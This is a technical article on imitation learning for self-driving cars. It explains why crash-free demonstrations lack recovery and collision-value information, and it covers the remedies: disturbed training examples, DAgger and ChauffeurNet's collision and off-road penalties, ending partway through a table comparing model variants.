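# Crash-free driving data and how developers of self-driving cars fill the gap

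## What crash-free driving records leave out

Imitation learning trains a self-driving car from recordings of people driving. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs the scene around a car with what the driver did next, and a neural network learns to predict the driver's action from the scene. The approach dates from the late 1980s, when the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small network that followed a road using camera and laser images. It appeals to developers because recording good driving is easier than writing rules for it.

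The drivers' competence also causes the method's main weakness. Competent drivers rarely drift out of their lane and almost never crash, so their recordings contain few examples of drifting and usually none of crashes. A car that learns only from these recordings does not learn how to recover from an error or how bad a crash is. Developers fill these gaps by artificially disturbing recorded trajectories, adding penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, staging dangerous situations, and training the car in simulation against a written reward.

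### Behavior cloning, open loop and closed loop

The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. The developer starts with a policy, a rule that turns what the car perceives into a planned path or control commands. In practice, the policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. For each recorded situation, the training program compares the network's prediction with what the human driver did, then adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over millions of examples.

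Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the basic version in mathematical form. Take n recorded drives of H steps each, and write x for a situation and a for the driver's action in it. Behavior cloning selects, among all the policies π that the network can represent, the one that disagrees with the driver in the smallest share of steps:

L(π) = (1/nH) × (number of recorded steps at which π(x) ≠ a)

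A predicted path almost never matches a recorded one exactly, so developers of driving policies usually measure error as a distance, such as the gap in meters between predicted and recorded positions, instead of counting disagreements. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of an error. A predicted position half a meter too far left adds the same amount to the loss whether it would put the car on empty road or into a cyclist.

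Developers can test the trained policy in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, they feed it recorded situations and measure how far its predictions fall from what the human driver did. Each new situation comes from the recording, with the car where the driver put it, regardless of what the policy predicted before. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, on a road or in a simulator, so its outputs affect the situations it faces next. Training can also run in closed loop.

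A policy can do well in open loop and fail badly in closed loop. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper on a driving network from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a network that receives the car's recent motion as part of its input. In the demonstrations, a car close to a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network can predict the stop by extending the deceleration, without using the sign. This works in open loop because the recording supplies the deceleration. In closed loop, the car has to start braking by itself, but its past motion contains no cue to do so, and it never stops.

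Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The rule might give a small positive number for each meter of progress, a small negative one for harsh braking and a large negative one for a collision. The policy tries actions and learns to maximize the expected total of these numbers. Demonstrations don't include them. In Foster and colleagues' setup, the learner receives recordings without rewards and aims to perform almost as well as the expert on a reward function it never observes.

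### How many crashes a dataset contains

Bansal and colleagues trained their network on about 60 days of continuous driving, split into 26 or 30 million examples (the paper gives both figures). They state that the data contain no real collisions, which is unsurprising, as a short calculation shows.

Sixty days of driving is 1,440 hours. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, which is plausible for a dataset without highway driving or long standstills, the car covers about 29,000 miles. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives an estimated 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 1.88 per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of crashes is about 0.05 in the 60 days and 0.19 in a dataset of 100,000 miles.

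This rate is somewhat too low for the purpose. It counts a collision between two cars once, although both cars would record it, and the national mileage includes long stretches of highway, which lower the rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a closer measure in *Rise of the machines*, which compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. They counted how often each vehicle was in a crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where all three researchers work, reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The human rate must therefore be about 4 per million miles (64/50 = 1.28, and 1.28/0.32 = 4). At that rate, we would expect 0.12 crashes in the 60 days and 0.4 in the 100,000 miles. IIHS also estimates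 that about half of crashes go unreported, and including those would double both numbers.

Crash rates depend heavily on what counts as a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares several groups of cars in San Francisco, including human-driven ride-hail cars, and every group has at least 14 crashes per million miles. By contrast, Waymo's published human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse is 0.22 per million miles across the company's cities, ranging from 0.10 in Phoenix to 0.43 in San Francisco.

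| Kind of crash | Source of the rate | Crashes per million miles | Expected in 29,000 miles | Expected in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, San Francisco | *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* | at least 14 | at least 0.4 | at least 1.4 |
| Police-reported, per vehicle, Waymo's cities | derived from IIHS | about 4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Police-reported, whole US | NHTSA | 1.88 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
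| Serious injury or worse | Waymo | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Fatal | NHTSA | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

If crashes occur independently at a rate of 4 per million miles, a dataset of 29,000 miles has an 89% chance of containing none, and one of 100,000 miles has a 67% chance. A larger dataset will include minor crashes, but fatal crashes are much rarer. At the national rate of one fatal crash per 91 million miles, a developer would need about 3,150 datasets the size of ChauffeurNet's to expect one.

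Companies with large fleets can record many millions of miles of driving, which will include some crashes. Recording more driving adds crashes but doesn't make them a larger share of the data. If a fleet records five training examples per second, averages 20 miles per hour and has 4 crashes per million miles, about one example in nine million comes from the last five seconds before a crash. Behavior cloning would also train the system to copy that example, because the method doesn't mark it as a failure.

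### The recovery gap

At 20 miles per hour, a heading error of one degree moves a car about 16 centimeters sideways every second. Human drivers correct this almost at once, so recordings of their driving contain many examples of cars near the middle of the lane and hardly any of cars half a meter off it and pointing at the curb.

A policy trained by behavior cloning constantly makes small errors of this kind, because no network predicts perfectly, and in closed loop the errors carry over from one moment to the next. After three seconds without a correction, the car is nearly half a meter out of position, in a situation the policy has had little training for. Its next prediction is likely to be worse and to take the car further out. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. The recovery gap is the lack of examples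 showing what to do after a driving error. An open-loop test barely detects the problem, because the recording puts the car back in its lane before every prediction. Researchers have known about the effect for as long as they have trained cars this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's work of 1988.

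Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result compactly. Suppose that a drive consists of T decisions and that each one costs between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the human driver with probability ε, measured in the situations that the human driver gets into. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the driver's by at most

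T²ε

The square comes from multiplying two bounds. Over T decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the policy may face unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each remaining decision, of which there are at most T. The product is T²ε.

Corrective feedback can bring the growth down to a straight line. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy drives, an expert states for every situation it gets into what the right action would have been, and the developer adds these answers to the dataset, retrains and starts again. Over the rounds the dataset fills up with the situations that the policy's own errors produce. If ε is now the error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most

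uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on.

A drive of 1,000 decisions lasts a little over three minutes at five decisions per second. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the first bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, a tenth of the worst possible total. The second, with u = 1, is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive raises the first to 400 and the second to 0.2. More ordinary demonstrations would help, but slowly. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the guaranteed error rate is inversely proportional to the number of recorded drives, so lowering the first bound from 100 to 0.1 takes a thousand times as much data. A 60-day dataset would have to grow to about 164 years of driving.

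Setting u = 1 is a favorable assumption, but a reasonable one for drift, where a good driver is back in the lane within a few steps. When one wrong action spoils everything that follows, as a crash does, u can be as large as T, and the second bound becomes quadratic too. Expert feedback therefore helps with the errors that lead up to a crash, but does little once the crash is unavoidable.

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and theorists disagree about how much it matters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to a policy's inability to get back on track after a mistake, but it also shows that in the worst case an algorithm with access to an expert, such as DAgger, cannot improve on behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues study behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving a very low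 probability to the action the driver took. With this loss, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with the length of the task, provided that the network can represent the expert's policy, uses the same rule at every step, and copies an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Human drivers are not that consistent, and for experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to a small u makes it linear again.

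Other recent results are more pessimistic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the controlled system is stable on its own. The instability comes from the feedback between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* argues that the milder results do not carry over to continuous control, because they require an impossibly precise estimate of the expert's policy. However, when Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, error did not grow with the length of the task. The theory shows that exponential growth is possible, but not how often it occurs.

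Bansal and colleagues found that their network, trained by imitation alone on all 60 days of driving data, would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or run into it. They name the accumulation of errors in closed loop as the key difficulty.

DAgger is awkward to use on a road because a half-trained policy has to steer the car into trouble while an expert supplies the correct actions. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also reports that demonstrations with good coverage avoid compounding error, even in an unstable system. Recovery examples, which start from a disturbed position and show a return to good driving, supply that coverage and address the lack of recoveries in crash-free data.

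### The value gap

Even if a developer had recovery examples for every possible drift, the demonstrations would still contain no information about how bad a crash is. This is the value gap, and it has a different cause from the recovery gap.

Two reward functions can assign the same values to everything in ordinary driving, such as progress, smooth braking and keeping a distance, but score a crash differently, one at −10 and the other at −10,000. Every step of a crash-free record receives the same score under both functions, so the record fits both equally well. This is true of any crash-free record, however long, because the crash penalty is never applied.

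The difference appears when the car can choose to take a risk. For example, overtaking might save time worth 5 and carry a 0.1% risk of a crash.

- With a crash at −10, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The move is worth 4.99 on balance, and a car that maximizes this reward overtakes.
- With a crash at −10,000, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The move is worth −5 on balance, and the car stays behind.

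This move breaks even if a crash is rated at −5,000. Records of risky choices could narrow the range, since a driver who understood the risk and declined the move must rate a crash as worse than −5,000.

A policy trained by behavior cloning can learn caution without a figure for the harm it avoids, as long as the car stays close to situations that the demonstrations cover well. Careful drivers slow down or keep their distance in dangerous places, and the policy copies them. Outside those situations, the policy has to extrapolate, and its training gives it no reason to treat an error toward a pedestrian as worse than an equal error toward an empty shoulder. Bansal and colleagues say of their own data that, without real collisions, the idea of avoiding them is only implicit and will not generalize well.

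Crash recordings would show how crashes unfold, which is useful for prediction, but someone would still have to assign a value to the outcome. The theory of compounding error does not supply that value either. Ross and colleagues note that the true costs of a task may be unknown, and their bounds hold for any cost function that stays between 0 and 1 per step. To apply the bounds to a car, a developer must first decide where on that scale to place a crash relative to a late arrival.

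Developers address the value gap with penalties and reward functions, which let them assign a crash a value that the demonstrations could not provide. In the overtaking case, changing that value from −4,000 to −6,000 is enough to keep the car in its lane.

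## Making recovery examples from ordinary driving

A recovery example pairs a view of the road from a position the human driver never got into with the correct response to it. Waymo's *Learning to Drive*, the company's summary of the ChauffeurNet project, dismisses the idea of having drivers produce these examples on purpose, since nobody wants an expert to climb curbs or come close to a collision just to show a network how to recover. Developers instead make recovery examples from ordinary driving by distorting camera images, mounting extra cameras, pushing the car off course while someone is driving it, or redrawing the scene in software.

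Only some of these methods take the correct response from a human driver. The others compute it with a formula or a planning program that the developers wrote, so the developers specified much of the recovery behavior by hand, even though the network receives it as demonstrations.

### Shifting the camera image

The first version of ALVINN, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), learned without any real driving, from 1,200 computer-generated images that showed the road from many positions and angles. The program that drew the images had the exact position of the road, so it could label each image with the correct steering curve, the one that would take the vehicle to the center of the road 7 meters ahead. The trained network steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-meter path through the woods of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a meter per second.

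Computer-generated images took about six hours to produce, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads performed poorly on a sharp real bend. Pomerleau therefore wanted the network to learn from camera images while a person drove. He foresaw that this would create a recovery gap, because the person would keep the van in the middle of the road. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes his solution, software that shifts and rotates each camera image to produce 14 more, in which the van appears up to 1.25 meters to the side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The software uses the camera's known position relative to the ground to calculate where each piece of road would appear from the new position. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a simpler version without rotation. It shifts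 the image seven times to each side, in steps of 0.25 meters, and moves the pixels at the bottom, which show nearby road, farther than those at the top.

Each shifted image needs a new steering label because the driver's steering no longer fits it. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and his formula gives the steering that would take the displaced van to the same point. Suppose the driver is going straight and the point is 10 meters ahead. If the shifted image shows the view from half a meter too far left, the new label is a right-hand curve with a radius of about 100 meters.

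During training, the program replaced 15 older images in a store of 200 with the 15 made from each new camera frame, then adjusted the network on the whole store. About 50 rounds were enough, and took five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. Separately trained networks then drove the van on a dirt road, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway, at up to 20 miles per hour and for up to half a mile. Neither paper includes a comparison with a network trained without the shifted images, so we can't tell from these results how much the shifts contributed to the method's success.

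Bojarski and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, also made recovery examples, partly with hardware. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield. The left camera records roughly what the center camera would see if the car were too far left, and the developers change the steering label so that it would bring the car back within two seconds. Software shifts the images to simulate positions between the cameras. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, used the same camera arrangement to teach a simulated car to follow a lane. They labeled the center images with the exact steering angle and the side images with adjusted angles. The finished policy needed only the center camera.

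Side cameras provide real images, but only from where they are mounted. Software can shift an image to other positions, but this works only if the scene is flat. A road surface is nearly flat, so a shifted image of it looks right. Shifting fails for a parked van because a camera a meter further left would see more of the van's side and different things behind it, and rearranging the existing pixels cannot reproduce either. These methods therefore suit lane keeping on an open road better than driving among other vehicles.

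### Pushing the car off course while a person drives

Another way to get a realistic view is to actually put the car in the wrong place. Codevilla and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. While a person drove, the software occasionally added a pulse to the steering that built up and died away. The car drifted as it might under a poorly trained policy, and the driver steered it back. The training labels contain only the driver's steering, because if they included the pulse, the network would learn to leave the lane as well as return to it.

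A stripped-down example shows why even small disturbances help. Let y be the car's distance from the center of the lane, and suppose that a good driver removes 20% of it at every decision:

y(next) = 0.8 × y

In recordings where the car is always perfectly centered, the offset y is always 0 and the driver never corrects anything. A policy that removes 20% of the offset at each decision and one that adds 10% both fit these recordings without error. The second policy turns an offset of 1 centimeter into 1.17 meters after 50 decisions (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117), which take ten seconds at five decisions per second. One example in which the car is 10 centimeters off center and the driver corrects by 2 centimeters is enough to distinguish the two policies.

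*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* also analyzes this remedy. In its setup, noise changes what the expert's system does, but the labels record the action the expert intended. Training on such data prevents errors from growing exponentially, provided the expert's control is stable, meaning that it shrinks small deviations. This condition matters for driving because a model trained on a driver who overcorrects will learn to overcorrect too.

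The developer still has to decide how much noise to add. *DART* (Laskey and colleagues, 2017) sets the noise so that the deviations resemble the errors the trained policy is likely to make. In a simulator or on an empty test track, the deviations can be as large as necessary. On a public road, they must be too small to endanger anyone, because the method involves deliberately steering a car badly near other people.

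### Starting from the policy's own errors

When developers add noise, they are guessing what errors the policy will make. DAgger, the corrective-feedback algorithm described above, uses the policy's actual errors, because the expert labels the situations the policy's own driving leads to.

The view is always realistic because the car really was there, but the labels are harder to get. A human expert has to say how they would steer a car that is not responding to their steering, often in the seconds before a crash. Li and colleagues describe human labeling as slow and prone to errors of judgment. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) say they could not use DAgger with the human driver whose style they wanted to copy. In simulation, a program with access to the exact position of every vehicle can replace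 the expert.

Li and colleagues built ADAPS on this idea and focused on accidents. Their policy drives in a three-dimensional simulator until it hits something. A second, two-dimensional simulator then reconstructs the accident, and WarpDriver, an existing collision-avoidance algorithm, finds the first moment at which it detects the danger and the last moment at which it can still avoid the crash. It plans a safe path from each recorded moment between the two. One accident on a straight road yielded 74 safe paths. The researchers placed the simulated car along these paths, recorded camera images with the matching steering angles, and added images from nearby positions labeled as safe or dangerous. The straight-road data contained about 98,000 images, of which about 34,000 showed ordinary lane following.

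They tested the policy with an obstacle at 50 different positions across the lane. When trained only on lane following, the policy hit the obstacle every time. After training on the straight-road accident, it avoided the obstacle at all 50 positions on the straight road but still crashed every time on a curved one. Once the data included an accident on the curve, it avoided every obstacle there too. This is strong evidence that accident data can teach avoidance, and fairly strong evidence that avoidance learned on one road may not transfer to a road of a different shape. A network of NVIDIA's design kept crashing even with the accident data. However, it could use only part of those data and had no component for classifying a situation as dangerous, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

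Li and colleagues also report that ADAPS produces over 200 times more training examples per round than DAgger. The ratio was 212 on the straight road but only 98 on the curve. They calculated these ratios by dividing the total number of images by the average number along a single safe path, so they reflect how many examples one accident can yield, not how much better the resulting policy drives.

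### Redrawing the scene around a disturbed car

ChauffeurNet's recovery examples need no accident, extra camera or second driver. Bansal and colleagues produce them from the recordings with the following procedure:

1. Take a stretch of recorded driving and keep its start and end points fixed.
2. Move the car's position near the middle by a random amount of up to 0.5 meters on each of the two axes, and turn its heading by a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way.
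3. Fit a smooth path through the original start, the disturbed point and the original end.
4. Discard the path if it bends too sharply for a car to follow.
5. Keep it even if it runs into another vehicle or leaves the road.
6. Give the example a tenth of the weight of a real one in training.

The network receives the scene with the disturbed point as the car's current position and learns to predict the second half of the path, which leads back to where the human driver went. In simulated tests that started the car out of position near a curve, the network trained without these examples never recovered, while every version trained with them recovered at least half the time.

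The procedure takes little computation because ChauffeurNet works from a top-down drawing of the scene rather than directly from camera images. A separate perception system makes the drawing from sensor data. It covers an area 80 meters square and shows the lanes, the planned route, the traffic lights and a box for every other road user. A developer disturbs the car by changing its coordinates and redrawing the scene. Each pixel covers 20 centimeters, so the largest sideways shift moves the scene by two and a half pixels, and nothing in the new picture is distorted or missing. Producing one set of drawings takes 8 milliseconds when the network is running on the car.

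ChauffeurNet's output also makes recovery examples easier to create. The model predicts a path, and a separate controller converts it into steering and braking. The correct response to a disturbance is therefore a curve, which a developer can calculate without modeling how the car reacts to its controls. Bansal and colleagues say that disturbances would be difficult to generate with raw sensor input or direct control outputs.

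The shape and duration of the return determine how the car will behave. A common choice for a smooth return is the minimum-jerk curve, which keeps changes in acceleration as small as possible. If the car starts at a distance d from its lane position and has T seconds to get back, its remaining offset after t seconds is

y(t) = d × (1 − 10s³ + 15s⁴ − 6s⁵), with s = t/T

and its highest sideways acceleration is about 5.8 × d/T².

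ChauffeurNet predicts ten positions at intervals of 0.2 seconds, so its path covers two seconds. If the car starts 0.5 meters out of position and returns over those two seconds, it is still 45 centimeters off after half a second, 25 after one second and 5 after one and a half. The acceleration peaks at 5.8 × 0.5/4 ≈ 0.7 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. If the car returns in one second, the peak is 2.9 m/s², close to a third of gravity and clearly a swerve. A network trained on one-second returns would learn to steer sharply to correct small errors, while very long returns would leave the car out of position for longer than necessary.

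### Learned simulators

Newer driving networks often take camera images as input, so developers again need to produce realistic views from places where the camera never was. They increasingly do this with simulators built from recorded drives.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, compares two simulators. One estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and uses those distances to redraw the image from a new position, a more elaborate form of Pomerleau's shift. The other is a world model, a neural network trained to generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movement. The world model also receives images from later in the recording, which give it a destination, so it can generate a path back to what the human driver did. It therefore supplies both the disturbed view and the correct response. The company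 trained policies in both simulators and used them in its driver-assistance system on real roads.

*RoaD* (2025) removes the need for a separate source of answers in another way. The policy drives in simulation, with guidance that pulls it toward the human driver's recorded route, and developers use these drives as new demonstrations. The examples start from the policy's own errors, as in DAgger, but nobody needs to label them. Their quality depends on the guidance, because without it the policy would learn to copy drives that stay off course.

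In both cases, the recovery is only as realistic as the simulator. Generated images may contain flaws that appear mainly when the simulated car has left the recorded route. A network could learn to correct its course only when it detects those flaws, and would then fail to do so on a real road, where they never occur. Projected camera images carry the same risk, but ChauffeurNet's drawings avoid it because they look equally clean from every position.

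### How large the disturbance should be

Disturbances that are too small leave the policy without guidance once it drifts beyond them, while those that are too large produce examples of situations a car would rarely get into, or of returns it could not carry out. Researchers have chosen very different limits. The table includes the start positions Kieto (2026) used in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, discussed below, and shows the results of applying the minimum-jerk formula to all four.

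| Study | Largest sideways shift | Largest rotation | Peak acceleration, return in 2 s | Peak acceleration, return in 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau, 1990 | 1.25 m | 6° | 1.8 m/s² | 7.2 m/s² |
| Pomerleau, 1991 | 1.75 m | none | 2.5 m/s² | 10.1 m/s² |
| Bansal and colleagues | 0.5 m | 60° | 0.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| Kieto | 0.25 m | 3° | 0.4 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |

At 20 miles per hour, a car with an uncorrected heading error of one degree would drift to ChauffeurNet's sideways limit in about three seconds. The heading limit of 60 degrees is much more extreme. At the same speed, a car that straightens out from that angle over two seconds needs an average sideways acceleration of 4.7 m/s² and ends up about 8.5 meters to the side, usually well off its own half of the road. It would have to turn even more sharply to rejoin the recorded path in the same time. The curvature filter presumably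 removes most such cases and leaves the milder ones.

Kieto's results raise the question of whether deliberate recovery examples are necessary at all. The policy learned from about 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's built-in autopilot, in 448 recordings with a median length of 30 seconds. None of them was made to teach recovery. The files support this, since the recordings designed for that purpose date from May 17, 2026, a week after the released policy was trained. Kieto still observed the policy leaving its lane or even the road, steering back and continuing along its route.

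However, the recordings contained small recoveries. To vary the routes, Kieto started each one with the car up to 0.25 meters to the side and turned by up to 3 degrees, and the autopilot corrected these offsets. As the lane example above suggests, a policy can learn which way to steer from a few small corrections, and it may apply the same rule to larger errors. Kieto considers this a natural hypothesis but did not test it by training a policy without the varied starts.

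The study also did not control for the route information that the policy receives. At every moment, the simulator gives the policy 25 points along the center of the lane, two meters apart, calculated from the car's true position. When the car drifts to the right, the points shift to the left relative to the car, so the policy can recover just by steering toward them. Markers for these points were also visible in the camera images. A real car could get similar information from a detailed map and precise positioning, but Kieto did not test how the policy drives when the points are missing or inaccurate.

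Kieto also did not count how often the policy recovered and how often it failed. The observations come from one researcher's own runs, with no other traffic. Kieto proposes a proper test, which nobody had run when the study appeared. It would start the car up to 3 meters off center and up to 30 degrees off course. A recovery would count if the car got within half a meter and 5 degrees of its lane position inside five seconds and stayed there for one second. Testing policies trained with no start variation, with the existing variation and with dedicated recovery routes would show what each adds. For now, the study gives reason to doubt that large recoveries always need large training disturbances, but it is too weak to justify leaving recovery examples out.

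### Keeping the disturbance out of normal driving

If a network's input includes the car's past positions, a recovery example also shows how the car got into trouble. ChauffeurNet's input includes positions from the previous eight seconds. In a disturbed example, these lead away from the recorded path and the target path leads back to it, so the network could learn to follow any bend with another. It might then swing back too early after steering around a parked car, or fail to react to a slow drift because the past positions form an almost straight line. A worse mistake is to set the car's current position before the disturbance, because the target path then includes the swerve out of the lane and the network learns to produce it.

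ChauffeurNet avoids the second mistake by placing the disturbance at the current position. It reduces the first problem with past-motion dropout, which erases the trail in half of the training examples and leaves only the car's current position. Bansal and colleagues introduced this technique for the stop-sign problem described earlier, but it should have the same effect here, because without a trail the network has to base the return on where the car is on the road. ALVINN steered from a single image, so it did not have the first problem.

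Even with the history hidden, artificial examples may change how the car drives when nothing is wrong. Acerbo and colleagues raise this objection to ChauffeurNet's method. They wanted a car to follow others on the highway the way a particular human driver does, but they had little data, recorded on a 29-kilometer road that takes about half an hour to drive. They argue that in a small dataset, artificial corrections could act as misleading outliers and contaminate the driving pattern. They did not test this. Their own method uses no artificial corrections, and they compared it only with plain behavior cloning, which drifted out of the lane after a few seconds.

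The objection is plausible for their purpose, because invented corrections don't show how a particular person drives. It is weaker for ChauffeurNet, which has 60 days of recordings and is meant to drive competently in general. Bansal and colleagues still reduce the weight of disturbed examples to a tenth so that the network does not acquire "a propensity for perturbed driving."

Some arithmetic shows why giving disturbed examples a low weight can help without canceling the recovery lesson. Suppose a network minimizes squared error and cannot distinguish between two examples, a real one in which the car should stay on course and a disturbed one in which it should move half a meter sideways. With equal weights, the network minimizes its error by moving the car 25 centimeters. If the disturbed example has a weight of 1/10, that distance falls to 0.1 × 50/1.1 ≈ 4.5 centimeters. But when the car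 is visibly out of position, hardly any real examples conflict with the disturbed ones, so the network can learn the full return even at the lower weight. The conflict is therefore worst for small disturbances, which look most like ordinary driving. Bansal and colleagues do not report results for other weights, so 1/10 is a reasonable setting but has not been shown to be the best.

Giving a recovery example a low weight does not correct it if its path is wrong. The curve-fitting step ignores other vehicles, and the procedure keeps paths that collide with them or cross a curb. A network trained only to imitate would learn to copy these crashes. Bansal and colleagues keep the paths because they also penalize any predicted position that overlaps another road user or lies off the road, and the artificial crashes provide training examples where those penalties apply.

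## Penalizing collisions and leaving the road

Bansal and colleagues use two penalties, a collision loss and an off-road loss, to keep ChauffeurNet from copying its artificial crashes. They specified both by hand instead of having the network learn them from recordings. Later developers have used the same hand-specified knowledge to rank candidate paths during training, or to check a finished path just before the car follows it.

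### The collision loss and the off-road loss

For each of the ten steps in its predicted path, ChauffeurNet outputs a position and a map of the space the car's body will take up. The body map, B, has 400 × 400 pixels, like the drawing of the scene, and gives the probability that the car will cover each pixel. A second map, Obj, has a 1 at every pixel that another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian occupies at that moment and a 0 everywhere else. If the image is W pixels wide and H pixels high, the collision loss for one step is

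L(collision) = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where the sum runs over all pixels. A pixel adds to the loss only if something is there and the network expects the car to be there too. The off-road loss uses a map, Road, with a 1 on the road and a 0 elsewhere:

L(off-road) = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × (1 − Road(x, y))

The training program sums both losses over the ten steps. Obj contains only road users, so the collision loss does not cover a fence or a concrete block on the road.

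Bansal and colleagues call these penalties and three other terms environment losses. One of the three, the geometry loss, penalizes any part of the car's predicted body that lies outside a car-wide band along the target path, regardless of speed. The other two train the network to predict where other road users will go and which areas are road.

The controller steers the car along the predicted positions, which the network outputs separately from the body map. The penalties therefore affect the driving indirectly. They change the parts of the network that produce both outputs, and they change each body map, which feeds into the prediction for the next step.

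### Why the collision loss fades

In a crash-free recording, the human driver's car never covers a pixel that another road user occupies. Once the network predicts the driver's path well, B is close to 0 wherever Obj is 1, so the collision loss is also close to 0 and no longer changes the network. Bansal and colleagues therefore expect the loss to have an effect only in the first rounds of training if the data contain nothing but real driving.

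When the path fitted to a disturbed example runs through a parked car, the imitation loss raises the predicted probability on the occupied pixels and the collision loss lowers it. This conflict remains however well the network imitates, so the collision loss has an effect throughout training.

Bansal and colleagues do not calculate which loss wins, but their formulas allow a rough estimate. Take a single pixel where the target path puts the car on top of another vehicle, and let b be the probability the network assigns to it. The imitation loss for the body map contributes −log b (the natural logarithm) and the collision loss contributes b. With a weight on each, the total is

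−w(imitation) × log b + w(environment) × b

This is smallest at b = w(imitation)/w(environment), or at b = 1 if the ratio is 1 or more. With equal weights, the minimum is therefore where the network predicts the crash with full confidence. Halving the imitation weight lowers the best b to 0.5. The other losses also affect the result, but the estimate suggests that a penalty with the same weight as imitation is too weak to stop a network from copying a crash in its training data.

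Bansal and colleagues address this conflict with imitation dropout, which turns off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples and leaves the environment losses on. When an artificial crash falls in that half, the network has no target position or speed to copy. The geometry loss still penalizes leaving the fitted path, but it doesn't depend on speed, so a prediction that stays on the path and stops before the obstacle satisfies both that loss and the collision loss. The network learns to make progress from the other half of the examples, which keep their imitation losses.

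### What an overlap leaves out

The formula measures a crash by its area in pixels. The following figures come from applying it to objects of assumed sizes, not from Bansal and colleagues.

Each pixel is 0.2 meters wide, and the image has 160,000 of them. A pedestrian who takes up a square 0.6 meters on each side covers 3 × 3 = 9 pixels. If the network is certain that the car will cover all nine, the loss for that step is 9/160,000 ≈ 0.00006. If the car instead scrapes along a parked car 5 meters long and overlaps it by 0.4 meters, it covers 25 × 2 = 50 of the parked car's pixels. The loss is then about 0.0003, more than five times as high as for running over the pedestrian.

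Summed over all ten steps, the penalty for hitting a standing pedestrian is more than three times as large at 5 miles per hour as at 20, although the slower car has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy. At 20 miles per hour, a 5-meter car moves 1.8 meters per step, so it completely covers the pedestrian for three steps, or 27 pixels in total. At 5 miles per hour, it moves 0.45 meters per step and covers the pedestrian for all ten, or 90 pixels.

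The formula has no term for speed, injury or who is hit. This makes little difference when there is a clear way through, because a path that touches nothing has a loss of zero. It matters when every path risks a collision, as in a narrow gap between a pedestrian and a parked car. For a single step, a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian has a lower expected loss (0.05 × 9 = 0.45) than a 1% chance of scraping the car (0.01 × 50 = 0.5).

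### The comparison of five models

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of the network and let them drive in a simulator. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes well, but they differed in three harder situations, each tested in 20 variations. One was the parked-car test, for which the researchers combined four locations with five starting speeds. Another was the recovery test near a curve, described earlier.

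| Model | Training | Imitation weight | Environment weight | Hit the parked car | Recovered from the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | imitation with past-motion dropout | 1 | 0 | about half the time | never |
| M1 | M0 plus disturbed examples | 1 | 0 | about half the time | at least half the time |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | 1 | 1 | about half the time | at least half the time |
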